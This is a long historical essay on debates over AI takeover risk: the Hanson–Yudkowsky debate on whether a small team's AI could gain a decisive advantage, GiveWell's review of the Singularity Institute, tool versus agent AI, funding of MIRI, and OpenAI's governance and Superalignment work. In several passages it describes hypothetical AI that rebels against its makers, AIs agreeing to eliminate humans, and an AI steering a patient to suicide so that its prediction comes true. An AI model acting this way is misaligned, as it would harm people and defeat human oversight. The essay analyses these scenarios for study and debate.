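The table gives Alder's advantage after six months. If Alder gains only one doubling in that time, its lead is never decisive. If it gains one doubling a month, it passes 50 only if it keeps everything secret. At two doublings a month, it passes 50 even with some leaks, but not if Birch closes half the gap every month.

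After six months Birch has the method as well, and both projects grow at the same speed. If nothing leaks, Alder keeps its advantage indefinitely. If 20 percent of the gap closes each month, a 60-fold advantage falls to 26-fold after one more month and to about 3-fold after six, so Alder would have to use its lead almost at once.

Yudkowsky expected growth to accelerate, which would widen Alder's lead. If Alder's capability doubles once in the first month, twice in the second and so on up to six times in the sixth, Alder ends up 32 times as capable as Birch, even if half the gap closes every month. Under steady growth of one doubling a month, it would end up twice as capable. If the acceleration continued for a seventh month, Alder would be more than 50 times as capable.

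The example includes only one rival, Birch. Overriding one rival is much easier than overriding the world, which is why Hanson could call a million-fold improvement inadequate. Alder would also need a way to turn its ability into power. Yudkowsky's route to nanotechnology began with ordering a few proteins by mail, and Hanson was struck by how intelligent this assumed a week-old machine would be when it had done nothing else that anyone could see.

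### Dangerous owners and dangerous machines

Late in the debate, in a post called "Friendly Projects vs. Products", Hanson asked what a Friendly AI was supposed to prevent. He distinguished between an unfriendly project, whose members win the race and treat everyone else badly, and an unfriendly product, which rebels against the people who made it.

Hanson's remedies for an unfriendly project would give the losers a share in the victory. Competitors could merge, exchange information or buy shares in one another. He had in mind the board game *Imperial*, in which players are bankers who finance countries at war. A banker whose country is under threat can fight or buy control of the country threatening it.

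To prevent an unfriendly product, developers would have to isolate their AI, test its values and slow down when they could not keep track of it. Hanson thought most of the danger came from the project leaders who underestimated the problem most. He suggested using prediction markets, where people bet on future events, to produce a consensus such leaders would believe. He also wanted developers to show that they could pay for any harm, perhaps through insurance, as he thought pit bull owners should.

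Yudkowsky said he was mainly worried about the product. He did not think tests on a weak AI would show how a strong one would behave, and he said nobody had the mathematics to guarantee that its goals would survive repeated self-improvement. Hanson asked why watching an AI develop slowly through near-human ability would tell people nothing useful. He also asked why it wouldn't be enough to convince others that the problem was this hard, since they would then work on it too and hold back until they had solved it.

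Neither kind of remedy can replace the other. If every company owned shares in its rivals, all of them would still suffer when one company's AI escaped. An AI that obeyed its owners perfectly would make it easier for them to seize power. Insurance also can't compensate anyone after a disaster that kills everyone. Hanson allowed that extremely destructive AIs might justify wider regulation.

A broad effort wouldn't necessarily protect humans. Yudkowsky pointed out that many AIs might keep pace with one another while leaving humans behind, and might then agree to get rid of us. Hanson replied that AIs would need property rights and other institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and would not want to threaten those institutions by exterminating humans. This is somewhat reassuring, but it assumes that the AIs couldn't design institutions that protected only AIs.

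A secret small team looks like an especially bad project. Hanson warned that if a group announced a plan to build an AI that would take over the world, most people who expected the plan to succeed would see it as an act of war, whatever values the group promised to give the AI.

### What has happened since 2008

Small teams have done better than a strict reading of Hanson would suggest. DeepMind and OpenAI both began as small groups and overtook research teams at much larger companies. Fewer than ten people built GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. But none of these early successes gave a decisive strategic advantage, and the teams grew. OpenAI credited almost 300 people with work on GPT-4 in 2023.

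By 2026 the industry looked much more like Hanson's forecast than Yudkowsky's. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all building models near the frontier, using broadly similar methods, and selling access to them. Computing budgets had grown far beyond what most small teams could raise. Companies had been able to copy one another's general methods even when they couldn't copy a finished model, whereas Yudkowsky had argued that incompatible designs would keep improvements inside one project.

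Hanson was less successful at predicting how AI would work. He called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical design, and he admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts by hand. He was right that AI would need a great deal of inherited human knowledge, but today's language models absorb most of it through a fairly general design that learns mainly from enormous quantities of text. Yudkowsky did no better. He said he was emphatically not using neural networks, which all the leading models now use, and he suspected that a 2008 desktop computer could run a mind roughly as formidable as a human one.

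This history is strong evidence against the idea that a small team could have beaten everyone with the methods of the past fifteen years. It is weaker evidence against a foom, because Yudkowsky expected the sharpest rise in capability once AIs could do AI research themselves, and that part of his prediction is only now being tested.

### Byrnes's case for a new method

Steven Byrnes, who defended parts of the institute's record against Wei Dai, thinks a small team might still outrun the world. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that language models will never become superintelligent and that a different kind of AI will. His evidence that a better method exists is the human brain. Its design has to fit into a fairly small genome, and people have used that same design, unmodified, to invent farming, computers and rockets. Nobody knows how the brain's main learning algorithm works, but Byrnes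 expects someone to find out, probably in 5 to 25 years.

Several of his guesses favour a small group:

- Training a human-level AI from scratch would take roughly one consumer gaming chip, about a thousandth of the computing power that companies used for language models in 2022.
- Getting from a method that seems irrelevant to superintelligence would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research. A well-known forecast based on language models, *AI 2027*, puts the work at millions of person-years.
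- The same step would take at most about two years, and might happen within one training run.

Byrnes reaches this conclusion without relying on recursive self-improvement. He thinks an AI that could do excellent AI research would already be good at nearly everything else. He compares it to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human was hard, but making it far better than any human took little further work. Since the new AI might go from useless to overwhelmingly capable before anyone put it to work, Byrnes sees no good way to stop it from gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

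One objection is that someone would already have found such a valuable method. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but gives examples such as Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He adds that many mathematical proofs that look elegant in hindsight took a lot of work to discover.

Language models might also find the new method before any person does, which would favour the large companies that run the best ones. Byrnes instead expects language models to help with the search only as research tools, comparable to a search engine. He also says he isn't sure he would care if they did find it, because he is mainly worried about what happens once the method exists. But whether language models find it first matters a great deal to the question of who builds advanced AI.

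His low estimate of the work also implies that a lead would be harder to keep. If 30 researchers can finish the job in a year, a company with thousands could repeat it quickly once it learned the main idea, and then run far more copies of the AI in its data centres. The small group would need to keep the idea secret or act before its rivals understood what it had. Byrnes thinks a group that was far ahead could use its lead for careful testing, but he expects this to gain it months at best.

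The two views lead to different advice about when to spend money on safety. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson said it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, because people would know more later and the resources had other uses. Byrnes wants researchers to prepare while the new method still looks obscure, because there may be almost no time between the first impressive result and superintelligence.

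## GiveWell's review of the Singularity Institute

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell in 2007 to find charities that could show good results for the money they spent. Admirers of the Singularity Institute kept asking GiveWell about it, and from 2010 to 2012 Karnofsky tried to work out whether it deserved donations. No outside charity evaluator had previously made a sustained attempt to judge a small AI safety organisation.

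Karnofsky was more sympathetic than most outsiders. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. But he doubted that the institute would make AI less dangerous, and he did not think donating to it was a strong opportunity to do good.

### An institute with no immediate plans for more money

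Karnofsky (2011) interviewed the institute's staff that February. The institute was spending about $500,000 a year and had brought in $500,000 to $700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from Peter Thiel. The staff told him they had no immediate plans for using more funding, although a team ready to build a Friendly AI might cost several million dollars a year. The institute therefore could not have used much more money than it was already receiving.

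Karnofsky accepted many of the institute's controversial premises but wanted evidence that it had the right people. He thought people with rare insights into intelligence should be able to produce something impressive along the way, such as better speech recognition or translation software. The staff were trying to publish in academic journals, but they were wary of patents and products that might help someone build an unfriendly AI. A donor who accepted this reasoning would have to trust the team without much of the usual evidence.

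The staff mentioned Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who had looked for a good rebuttal of their ideas, found none and become a donor. Karnofsky talked with Tallinn by phone that May, and they continued by email (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Karnofsky said the institute's research was a bit like trying to design Facebook before the Internet existed. Tallinn put the probability of dying in an AGI disaster in double digits, so he compared his position to that of a patient with a terminal disease, for whom doing nothing is much worse than looking for a cure, even if it is a bad time to look.

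Tallinn also compared the work to defusing a bomb. Dario Amodei, a scientist who later co-founded Anthropic, was on the call and thought this comparison assumed too much knowledge. In his view, there might be no bomb, or it might look quite different from what they imagined, and the actions they associated with defusing it might set it off.

Tallinn agreed that the institute seemed to have enough money for what it was doing. He wanted it to find ways to use more money, and also wanted many more research groups that cared about safety. He knew of two to five such groups.

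### Would a "Friendly" AI be safe?

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) announced that GiveWell would not recommend the institute. He thought withholding money from it would probably do more for its mission than donating.

Karnofsky's first objection was to Friendly AI itself. He imagined the institute building an enormously powerful AI, with what it considered an airtight argument that the AI's goals were Friendly, and launching it after a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. He put the chance of a disaster above 90 percent. The programmers might fail to translate their values into mathematics, or they might translate them perfectly and discover that those values lead to terrible results. Even an AI with the right goals might misunderstand the world, and nobody might notice until the world had changed a great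 deal. He thought complex plans usually fail when people can't test them and correct their mistakes as they go.

In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Luke Muehlhauser (2012), the institute's executive director, agreed that Friendly AI was very hard and added some difficulties. The best researchers might not be clever enough, and perhaps nobody would be altruistic enough to build a Friendly AI instead of one that made them king of the universe. But he thought not trying was worse, because then people would almost certainly get an unfriendly AI. He thought the first objection was weak unless Karnofsky could point to a safer approach.

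This reply assumes that a failed attempt would leave people no worse off. If the institute launched a faulty AI ten years before anyone else could have built one, everyone would lose those ten years and any chance of using them to find a better method.

### Tools and agents

Karnofsky thought it would be safer to build an AGI as a "tool" than as an "agent". Google Maps is a tool because it scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent does the same calculation but then carries out the best action itself. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action, so Karnofsky expected that they could run an AGI as a tool. People could then use it to study Friendly AI and test designs before giving any AI the power to act. It might help so much that it made all the earlier theory irrelevant. It bothered him that the institute had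 published almost nothing about this idea.

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, argued that tools have hidden dangers too. An AGI can't examine every possible plan, so its answer depends partly on how it searches, and people may be unable to check the result. For example, it might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer when no human can verify that the protein will fold as predicted. If the programmers then require plans that people can understand, the AI has to predict how people will react to its explanations. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the AI reports that death is certain and close. The patient then commits suicide, which makes the prediction accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

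Yudkowsky thought that Friendly AI researchers would learn to spot such faults in the mathematics before anyone ran the program, and that the world would need these specialists whether people built tools or agents. He also denied that the institute had been negligent, since I. J. Good, Marvin Minsky and Demis Hassabis hadn't considered tool AI the obvious solution either. A lot of software already acts without human approval, such as the programs that adjust a car's fuel mix or trade shares in microseconds.

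Muehlhauser also worried about competition. Agents are powerful, so even if the first six teams were careful enough to build only tools, the seventh might build an agent and destroy the world. Karnofsky had already considered this. He thought a programmer reckless enough to release an agent for the sake of power would not slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness, so security measures to stop such people would be more useful.

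Tallinn had pointed out in his emails that turning a tool into an agent might be trivial, because someone could write a short program that repeatedly asks the tool what to do next and then does it. Karnofsky replied that he would be more worried about a person using the tool to gain control of the world. If Karnofsky was right, making AI a tool would reduce one danger but not the worry about who controls it.

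AI companies have since sold chatbots that mainly answer questions and then turned similar models into agents that carry out long tasks. Karnofsky was right that very capable AI could begin as close to a tool, but it did not stay that way, as Muehlhauser and Tallinn predicted.

### A chain of assumptions

Karnofsky's third objection was that the institute's work mattered only if many things turned out to be true. AGI would have to arrive in a sudden jump, before less general AI had changed the world or given people much better ways to think about the problem. It would also have to be the kind of AI for which "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" were useful categories. In ordinary software the distinction often hardly exists, because programmers judge a program's intelligence by how well it does what they want. Karnofsky thought it more than 90 percent likely that the institute's distinction would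 end up looking irrelevant, unimportant or nonsensical.

Muehlhauser replied that the case for the work needed much weaker assumptions:

1. Machines will eventually perform most tasks.
2. They won't necessarily do things that people like.
3. Research and better coordination can make good behaviour more likely.
4. People should start now, because the work may take a long time and few others are doing it.

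None of this requires an AI that suddenly rewrites itself. Muehlhauser added that the change could still be quick if there was enough spare hardware to run billions of copies of the first AGI. He described a Friendly AI team as a group of experts who could judge which research would still be relevant as AI changed, so the team did not have to bet on one design.

This is a better argument than the one Karnofsky attacked, but it does less to show that donors should fund this particular institute. Commenting on Muehlhauser's reply, Karnofsky said that the broader the institute's mission was, the more impressive its team should be. A group that offers expertise on the whole problem of AI risk can be compared with every university and company that could study it, whereas a group that studies one neglected piece of mathematics may have no competitors. Another commenter asked Karnofsky what organisation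 would meet his standard, and how likely it was to appear within ten years if the institute's donors saved their money.

### Doubts about the organisation

Karnofsky's remaining complaints were about the institute's competence:

- It had not argued its case clearly or won impressive endorsements. He had heard Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil speak, and he doubted that either agreed with its specific views.
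- It avoided tests that it might fail, and had few goals that outsiders could measure.
- Its staff and supporters seemed to believe they were unusually rational, but he had seen no compelling evidence of it.
- It spent most of its time on things other than AI or the theory of Friendliness, such as blog posts and rationality training.
- In 2009 it lost $118,803 to theft, when its budget for the year was $541,080.

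Muehlhauser conceded much of this. In a comment under Karnofsky's post, he recalled that when he joined as an intern in April 2011, he felt uncomfortable asking people to donate. Since that September, the institute had gained a strategic plan, a proper donor database, monthly progress reports and three or four people who regularly checked the bank accounts. A colleague suggested that these improvements had required more money. Muehlhauser disagreed, since many of them came from *Nonprofits for Dummies*, and wrote that the real barrier had been "a gap in general rationality".

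He defended the institute on other points. It had concentrated on building a movement because a research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and some exceptional mathematicians, and the institute had neither. He said commercial products would have been a distraction. Two former employees had taken the stolen money, and courts had ordered them to repay it. Yudkowsky added that the board had reported the theft even though it expected to lose donations, partly because embezzlers tend to move from one charity to the next until one reports them.

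Karnofsky advised donors who cared about human extinction to put their money into a fund and wait for a better organisation. Muehlhauser thought it would be easier to reform the institute than to replace it, because it already had donors, staff and experience with an unusually difficult cause. His record as a reformer partly supports this view. But if many of the reforms cost very little, they don't show that the institute needed a larger budget.

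### A tiny chance of an enormous benefit

Some supporters told Karnofsky that even if the institute's arguments were weak and its staff unimpressive, its goal was so important that a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. Their argument uses expected value, the size of a benefit multiplied by its probability.

Muehlhauser's reply quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who conservatively estimated that an existential catastrophe would destroy 10^16 human lives. The estimate is based on a billion people living on Earth at any time for the next billion years, each for a century. If a $1 million donation lowered the probability of the catastrophe by one in a trillion, it would save an expected 10^16 × 10^−12, or 10,000, lives at $100 each. A charity that saves one life for every $5,000 would save 200 with the same money.

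The argument's weak point is the one-in-a-trillion figure, which is made up. If the correct number is one in a quadrillion, the expected benefit falls to 10 lives and the ordinary charity is better. If the donation *raises* the risk by one in a trillion, the expected result is 10,000 lives lost. It is hard to imagine what evidence a donor could use to determine which of these is true.

Karnofsky had discussed this in 2010 with Nick Beckstead, who later worked for him, in the comments under GiveWell's post. Beckstead compared the donation to voting. In some swing states, the chance that one vote decides a presidential election is about 1 in 10 million, yet voting can be reasonable. An effort with the same chance of reducing existential risk by one percentage point would reduce it by one in a billion on average, which is worth about seven lives even counting only the seven billion people then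 alive.

Karnofsky said he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had high confidence in the numbers, but he distrusted vague stories with no serious evidence behind them. People can't reliably tell a probability of one in a million from one in a trillion trillion, so they choose a number that feels small, and a large enough stake still makes the expected value huge. He called this "Pascal's Mugging", after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money and promises an astronomically large reward. He was also bothered that the argument would sound just as good for almost any plan and any staff.

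Beckstead answered that people can be unsure of a probability and still be confident that it is above some minimum. This argument works well for the probability that AI is dangerous, but less well for the effect of a donation, which could be harmful and so has no minimum above zero.

Karnofsky gave the theory of Friendliness less than a 10 percent chance of being relevant, and he gave a supposedly Friendly AI less than a 10 percent chance of turning out well. Together these estimates put the chance of success below 1 percent. But 0.1 percent of 10^16 lives is still ten trillion, so low odds alone could not have justified his refusal. His refusal also depended on his distrust of such calculations and his fear that the institute would make things worse.

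The institute's leaders also rejected the argument. Muehlhauser wrote that they thought the probability of a large impact was more than tiny. The quality of the team therefore became the main point of dispute again.

### The conversation of October 2013

By 2013 the institute had become MIRI and was focusing on technical research. MIRI (2014) published a record of a meeting that October among Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser, Karnofsky, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt. Amodei was then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, and Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science there.

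Karnofsky asked whether MIRI should focus mainly on building its own Friendly AI, perhaps with a partner, or on producing research that anyone could use. According to the transcript, Yudkowsky thought civilisation wasn't handling the problem, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". He would accept another builder only if it had shown far more concern for safety from the beginning than existing projects had. Muehlhauser's reasons for doing technical research depended less on who built the AI. He thought technical research attracted brighter people and more academic interest than strategy research, and he expected some strategic insights to come only from trying to design a safe system.

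Which plan makes sense depends on whether safety has to be part of an AI's original design. If researchers can add it to almost any AI, a small team can publish its methods and let others build the AI. If they can't, the team must either build the AI itself or persuade other builders to change their designs.

Muehlhauser compared Friendly AI to autopilot software, which engineers design very differently from ordinary programs because they need guarantees about how it will behave. Steinhardt thought the difference was a matter of degree. The more safety research people do, the later in the process builders can use it. Designing for safety from the start requires the least research, but someone has to convince the builders to do it.

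Amodei asked whether it would be unsafe for a Friendly AI to include a vision system that worked well but that nobody could understand internally. Yudkowsky was basically happy to include a well-understood learning algorithm if it only told the AI about the world. He was much more nervous about parts that choose actions, especially actions that change the AI's own code, because one error there could permanently distort its goals. He thought one might reuse useful parts of someone else's AI in a Friendly one, but probably couldn't add Friendliness to a finished system.

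Steinhardt also asked why statistical testing wouldn't be enough. Yudkowsky said that a superintelligence would be operating in conditions that no earlier test had included, whereas after a thousand good draws from a barrel, he would trust the next draw from the same barrel. Steinhardt was less worried about a sudden terrible decision, because in a robust system like the brain no single part makes decisions alone.

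Today's companies have mostly done what Yudkowsky advised against. They train large networks that nobody fully understands and then train them further to behave well. This approach has let them use safety methods from outsiders, as Steinhardt's view would suggest, but they haven't tested those methods on a superintelligence, the case Yudkowsky cared about.

### What changed Karnofsky's mind

Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, described himself as a former sceptic who now advocated funding work on AI risk. In a longer document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he wrote that in 2012 he had assumed that a topic this important must have experts, and that they ignored the institute because they had good counterarguments. He thought the distinction between tools and agents was probably one of those counterarguments.

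In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues mostly weren't interested in the danger or were afraid of looking unserious, but didn't necessarily have reasons for dismissing it. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* then made much the same case as MIRI. It received a lot of positive attention, though Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, and the criticisms he saw did not persuade him. None of the AI researchers he came across used his argument about tools. He also learned more about reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and reward, and realised that agents might be easier to build than tools. By early 2015 he had concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise.

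This new evidence was mainly about the danger from AI, though Karnofsky also thought MIRI had become better organised. He could now believe that AI safety deserved a lot of money without believing that MIRI should receive most of it.

### Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving, gave MIRI $500,000 in August 2016. MIRI (2016) said this was the largest grant it had ever received. Open Philanthropy said it made the grant "despite our strong reservations about MIRI’s research".

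Those reservations followed an elaborate review of five recent results, which MIRI chose. Open Philanthropy sent the papers to eight outside academics and to its technical advisers, who included Amodei and Steinhardt. One staff member spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research programme. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's models, led to transformative AI within 20 years. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion, whether or not it had made real progress. That may have been true, but it also meant that a bad review could hardly count against MIRI.

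MIRI could now say how it would use more money. With $3 million to $4 million a year, up from about $2 million, it would employ nine core researchers and several assistants, and it would put anything beyond that into prizes. Open Philanthropy considered giving $1.5 million a year and decided against it. It still gave a smaller sum, because it might have misjudged the research, few other people were working on the problem full-time, and MIRI thought differently from everyone else in the field. It also wanted to recognise MIRI for explaining the alignment problem early. But it thought MIRI's undiplomatic manner had put some mainstream researchers off the subject.

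In October 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of its budget. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* attributes the increase largely to an outstanding machine learning researcher's very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. Most of the advisers' arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but it was now more confident that the research had some real chance of being extremely valuable. It had also funded other groups by then, so a large grant would look less like a special endorsement.

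Open Philanthropy added $2.65 million in February 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020, which brought its general support for MIRI to about $14.6 million. A committee chose the 2019 grant and saw the pros and cons much as before. But once MIRI kept most of its results private, outsiders could no longer review much of the work as they had reviewed logical induction. In 2020, the year of the largest grant, MIRI admitted that its secret programme had largely failed.

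## OpenAI and Anthropic

The Singularity Institute had trouble finding uses for a few million dollars a year. OpenAI and Anthropic also began as small groups of people who thought advanced AI could be disastrous, but they set out to build it with deep learning and soon needed billions. Donors would not give that much, so both turned to investors and tried to keep them from taking control.

### A non-profit that would share its work

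*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes messages that Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, sent to Elon Musk in 2015. In May, Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". By June he had a plan for a group of seven to ten people. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. The aim was to spread the power of AI widely, but when it wasn't obvious what was good for the world, five wealthy men would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

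The public version left the five out. That December, OpenAI (2015) announced a non-profit research company with Ilya Sutskever as research director, Greg Brockman as chief technology officer and seven other founding researchers and engineers. The company would encourage them to publish and would share any patents with the world. Donors had committed $1 billion, though OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. Musk had insisted on the large figure because $100 million would sound hopeless beside the budgets of Google and Facebook, and he had promised to cover whatever others didn't give. Fortune (2024) reported that, by OpenAI's own count, Musk eventually gave the non-profit under $45 million, while other donors together gave over $90 million.

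Altman and Musk explained the reasoning to the journalist Steven Levy, who asked whether open AI might help a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most people are good and together they contain the bad ones. He expected many AIs to restrain an occasional villain in the same way, and was more afraid of a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else. Musk was particularly worried about DeepMind. In February 2016 he wrote that the company was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". OpenAI's founders hoped that publishing research would help bring about the kind of world Hanson had predicted, with many AIs of similar ability.

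### Would openness arm the careless?

Six days after the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander (2015) argued in *Should AI Be Open?* that the founders should have been guarding against a careless researcher instead of Dr. Evil. He imagined two researchers. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and will test hers for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about this and wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. The hope had been that Dr. Good would have an advantage, because the best researchers would understand the danger and join her. But if she publishes everything she learns, Dr. Amoral can download it and launch an AI while she is still testing, so the most careless person in the world would determine how fast AI is developed.

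Alexander thought openness made sense only if AI improved slowly and was easy to control. If its abilities jumped suddenly, people would have little time to counter one another's AIs with their own. If a suddenly powerful AI did obey its owner, a malicious owner would be a real danger, and nobody should give such a person research. If AI improved gradually and was controllable, one company might get a monopoly, but Alexander expected governments to break it up, as they had threatened to do with Microsoft. He thought even a world run by Google would be much less bad than extinction.

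His confidence in governments is the weakest part of his argument. A government might want the monopoly for itself, and an AI-assisted coup could begin inside one. He also pictured Dr. Amoral running the plans on a supercomputer, but few people now have one big enough. Publishing a training method in 2026 mainly helps companies and states with large data centres. Many more people benefit when a finished model is published, because running a model takes far less hardware than training it.

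Somebody sent Alexander's post to Musk, who forwarded it to his colleagues on 2 January 2016, when OpenAI was three weeks old. Sutskever summarised the argument accurately and largely accepted it. He wrote that it would make sense to be less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI, and that the "Open" in its name meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed. He added that it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing everything was the right policy for a while because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied, "Yup".

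This wasn't entirely a secret. In March, Brockman wrote in a draft answer to a Wired fact checker that it might later be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. The launch announcement also had a qualification at first. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced it that day with AI spread as widely "as is possible safely", while OpenAI's page now has only "as possible". But a researcher who joined because of the promise to publish might have wanted to know that the research director already expected to end it. In 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 without describing its size or how it was built, citing both competition and safety.

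### One person in control of AGI

In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that powerful ideas come from top people, and that huge clusters of computers "play a less important role". Sixteen months later he thought 95 percent of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. Previously, a big cluster had only let a company run more experiments at once, which wasn't much of an advantage, so a university laboratory could compete with Google. But engineers had since learned to use hundreds of chips on one experiment, and a competitive group now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger.

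People at OpenAI who had assumed that a small, cheap team would be enough saw that assumption fail. In July 2017 Sutskever wanted to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, and from 55 staff to 200 by January 2020. He guessed that building AGI would take less than $10 billion in hardware. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together now spend that much on equipment about every five days, though not all of it is for AI. Brockman sketched a path for Musk in which OpenAI would be a non-profit until the end of 2017, a company from 2018, and then a "Government project (when: ??)".

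The founders agreed that they needed a company but disagreed about who would run it. Most of the emails come from OpenAI (2024), which chose them to embarrass Musk during a lawsuit, but his own words about control are clear. He wanted to be chief executive and to appoint four directors, while the other founders would appoint three. A colleague who acted as go-between understood that he wanted 50 to 60 percent of the shares. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly because the board would grow to 12 or 16 people and his influence would fall to 25 percent.

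Sutskever and Brockman nearly accepted. On 20 September they wrote to Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk feared that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create an AGI dictatorship. Sutskever and Brockman shared this fear, so they thought it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to. They thought that a person who kept absolute control until the company was close to AGI might decide not to give it up, though they did not accuse Musk of planning to become a dictator.

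They also had doubts about Altman. They didn't understand why he cared so much about being chief executive, and they asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They valued the way Altman and Musk balanced each other. Musk ended the discussions within minutes, later proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, and left in February 2018. Altman became chief executive the following year.

Sutskever and Brockman also rejected Musk's suggestion that their greatest power was their ability to resign. They thought the company would matter more than any individual once it was on track to build AGI. They were right about individuals, but the staff as a whole turned out to have a lot of power.

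### From capped profit to ordinary shares

In March 2019 OpenAI created a company inside the non-profit. Investors' profits were capped, at 100 times their money for the first investors, and anything above the caps would go to the non-profit, whose board kept control. In a 2022 message that OpenAI published, apparently Altman's draft reply to Musk, the writer says they saw no other way to raise enough capital and still "give the AGI to humanity", and that the board could cancel all the equity if safety required it. An early investor who put in $1 billion could make $100 billion, so the cap would matter only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in history, which its founders thought was quite possible.

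The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying it no longer had confidence in him. Sutskever and other senior staff had complained about his honesty and his handling of safety. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no vote on the board, but it offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman was back in charge on 22 November, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

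The board had every legal power it needed. But if the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have built the same AI there, outside the board's control. The directors had also explained themselves badly, and a board that publicly gave a clear safety reason might not have lost. Still, any board that wants to stop a popular chief executive has to persuade the employees, many of whom hold shares that would lose value in a halt.

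In December 2024 OpenAI proposed changing this structure by giving the non-profit shares in place of control. It abandoned the plan to end the non-profit's control in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. OpenAI completed a restructuring that October. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The company became a public benefit corporation, which may weigh a public mission against profit, and the restructuring removed the caps. The Foundation began with about 26 percent of the shares and had 22.5 percent in 2026, slightly less than Microsoft. It can receive more if the company's value rises enormously, but it has lost its claim to everything above the caps.

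### Where the lawsuits stand

Musk sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a business without his knowledge. He wanted up to $134 billion in "ill-gotten gains" and the removal of both men. The Daily Journal reported that his lawyer compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop has taken over and is selling the Picassos. OpenAI's lawyers answered that his donations had come with no conditions, and that he had proposed a for-profit company himself when he expected to control it.

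On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict. Fortune (2026) reported that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot". Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit. He has a point, since the jurors answered only questions about the time limit, according to the verdict form covered in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). No court has decided whether the founders broke a promise to the public. But the judge suggested that the appeal would be difficult, because when the time limit ran out is a question of fact and the jury had plenty of evidence.

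In late May, Swift (2026) reported in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* that Musk's lawyers were also preparing for a possible second phase of the case, on competition law. A separate suit by Musk's companies goes before a jury in Fort Worth in March 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026). The suit accuses OpenAI of conspiring with Apple to monopolise the chatbot market and does not concern the restructuring. Apple settled in September.

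### The Superalignment team

OpenAI made its clearest promise of dedicated resources on 5 July 2023, when it set up the Superalignment team under Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team's four-year goal was to solve the main technical problems of controlling superintelligence. OpenAI pledged it 20 percent of the computing power the company had "secured to date", for use over that period.

Leike and Sutskever chose to work on supervision. People train today's models partly by judging their answers, and they won't be able to judge the work of an AI much more capable than they are. The plan was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run many copies of it, which is why the team needed so many chips. Its best-known experiment, published in December 2023, used a weak model in place of the human supervisor. The team trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable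 as GPT-2, including its mistakes. On language tasks, GPT-4 usually did much better than the weaker model, and with some help it performed at about the level of GPT-3.5. A weak supervisor could therefore draw out some of a stronger model's ability, although a good deal was lost. The team also ran a $10 million grant programme for outside researchers.

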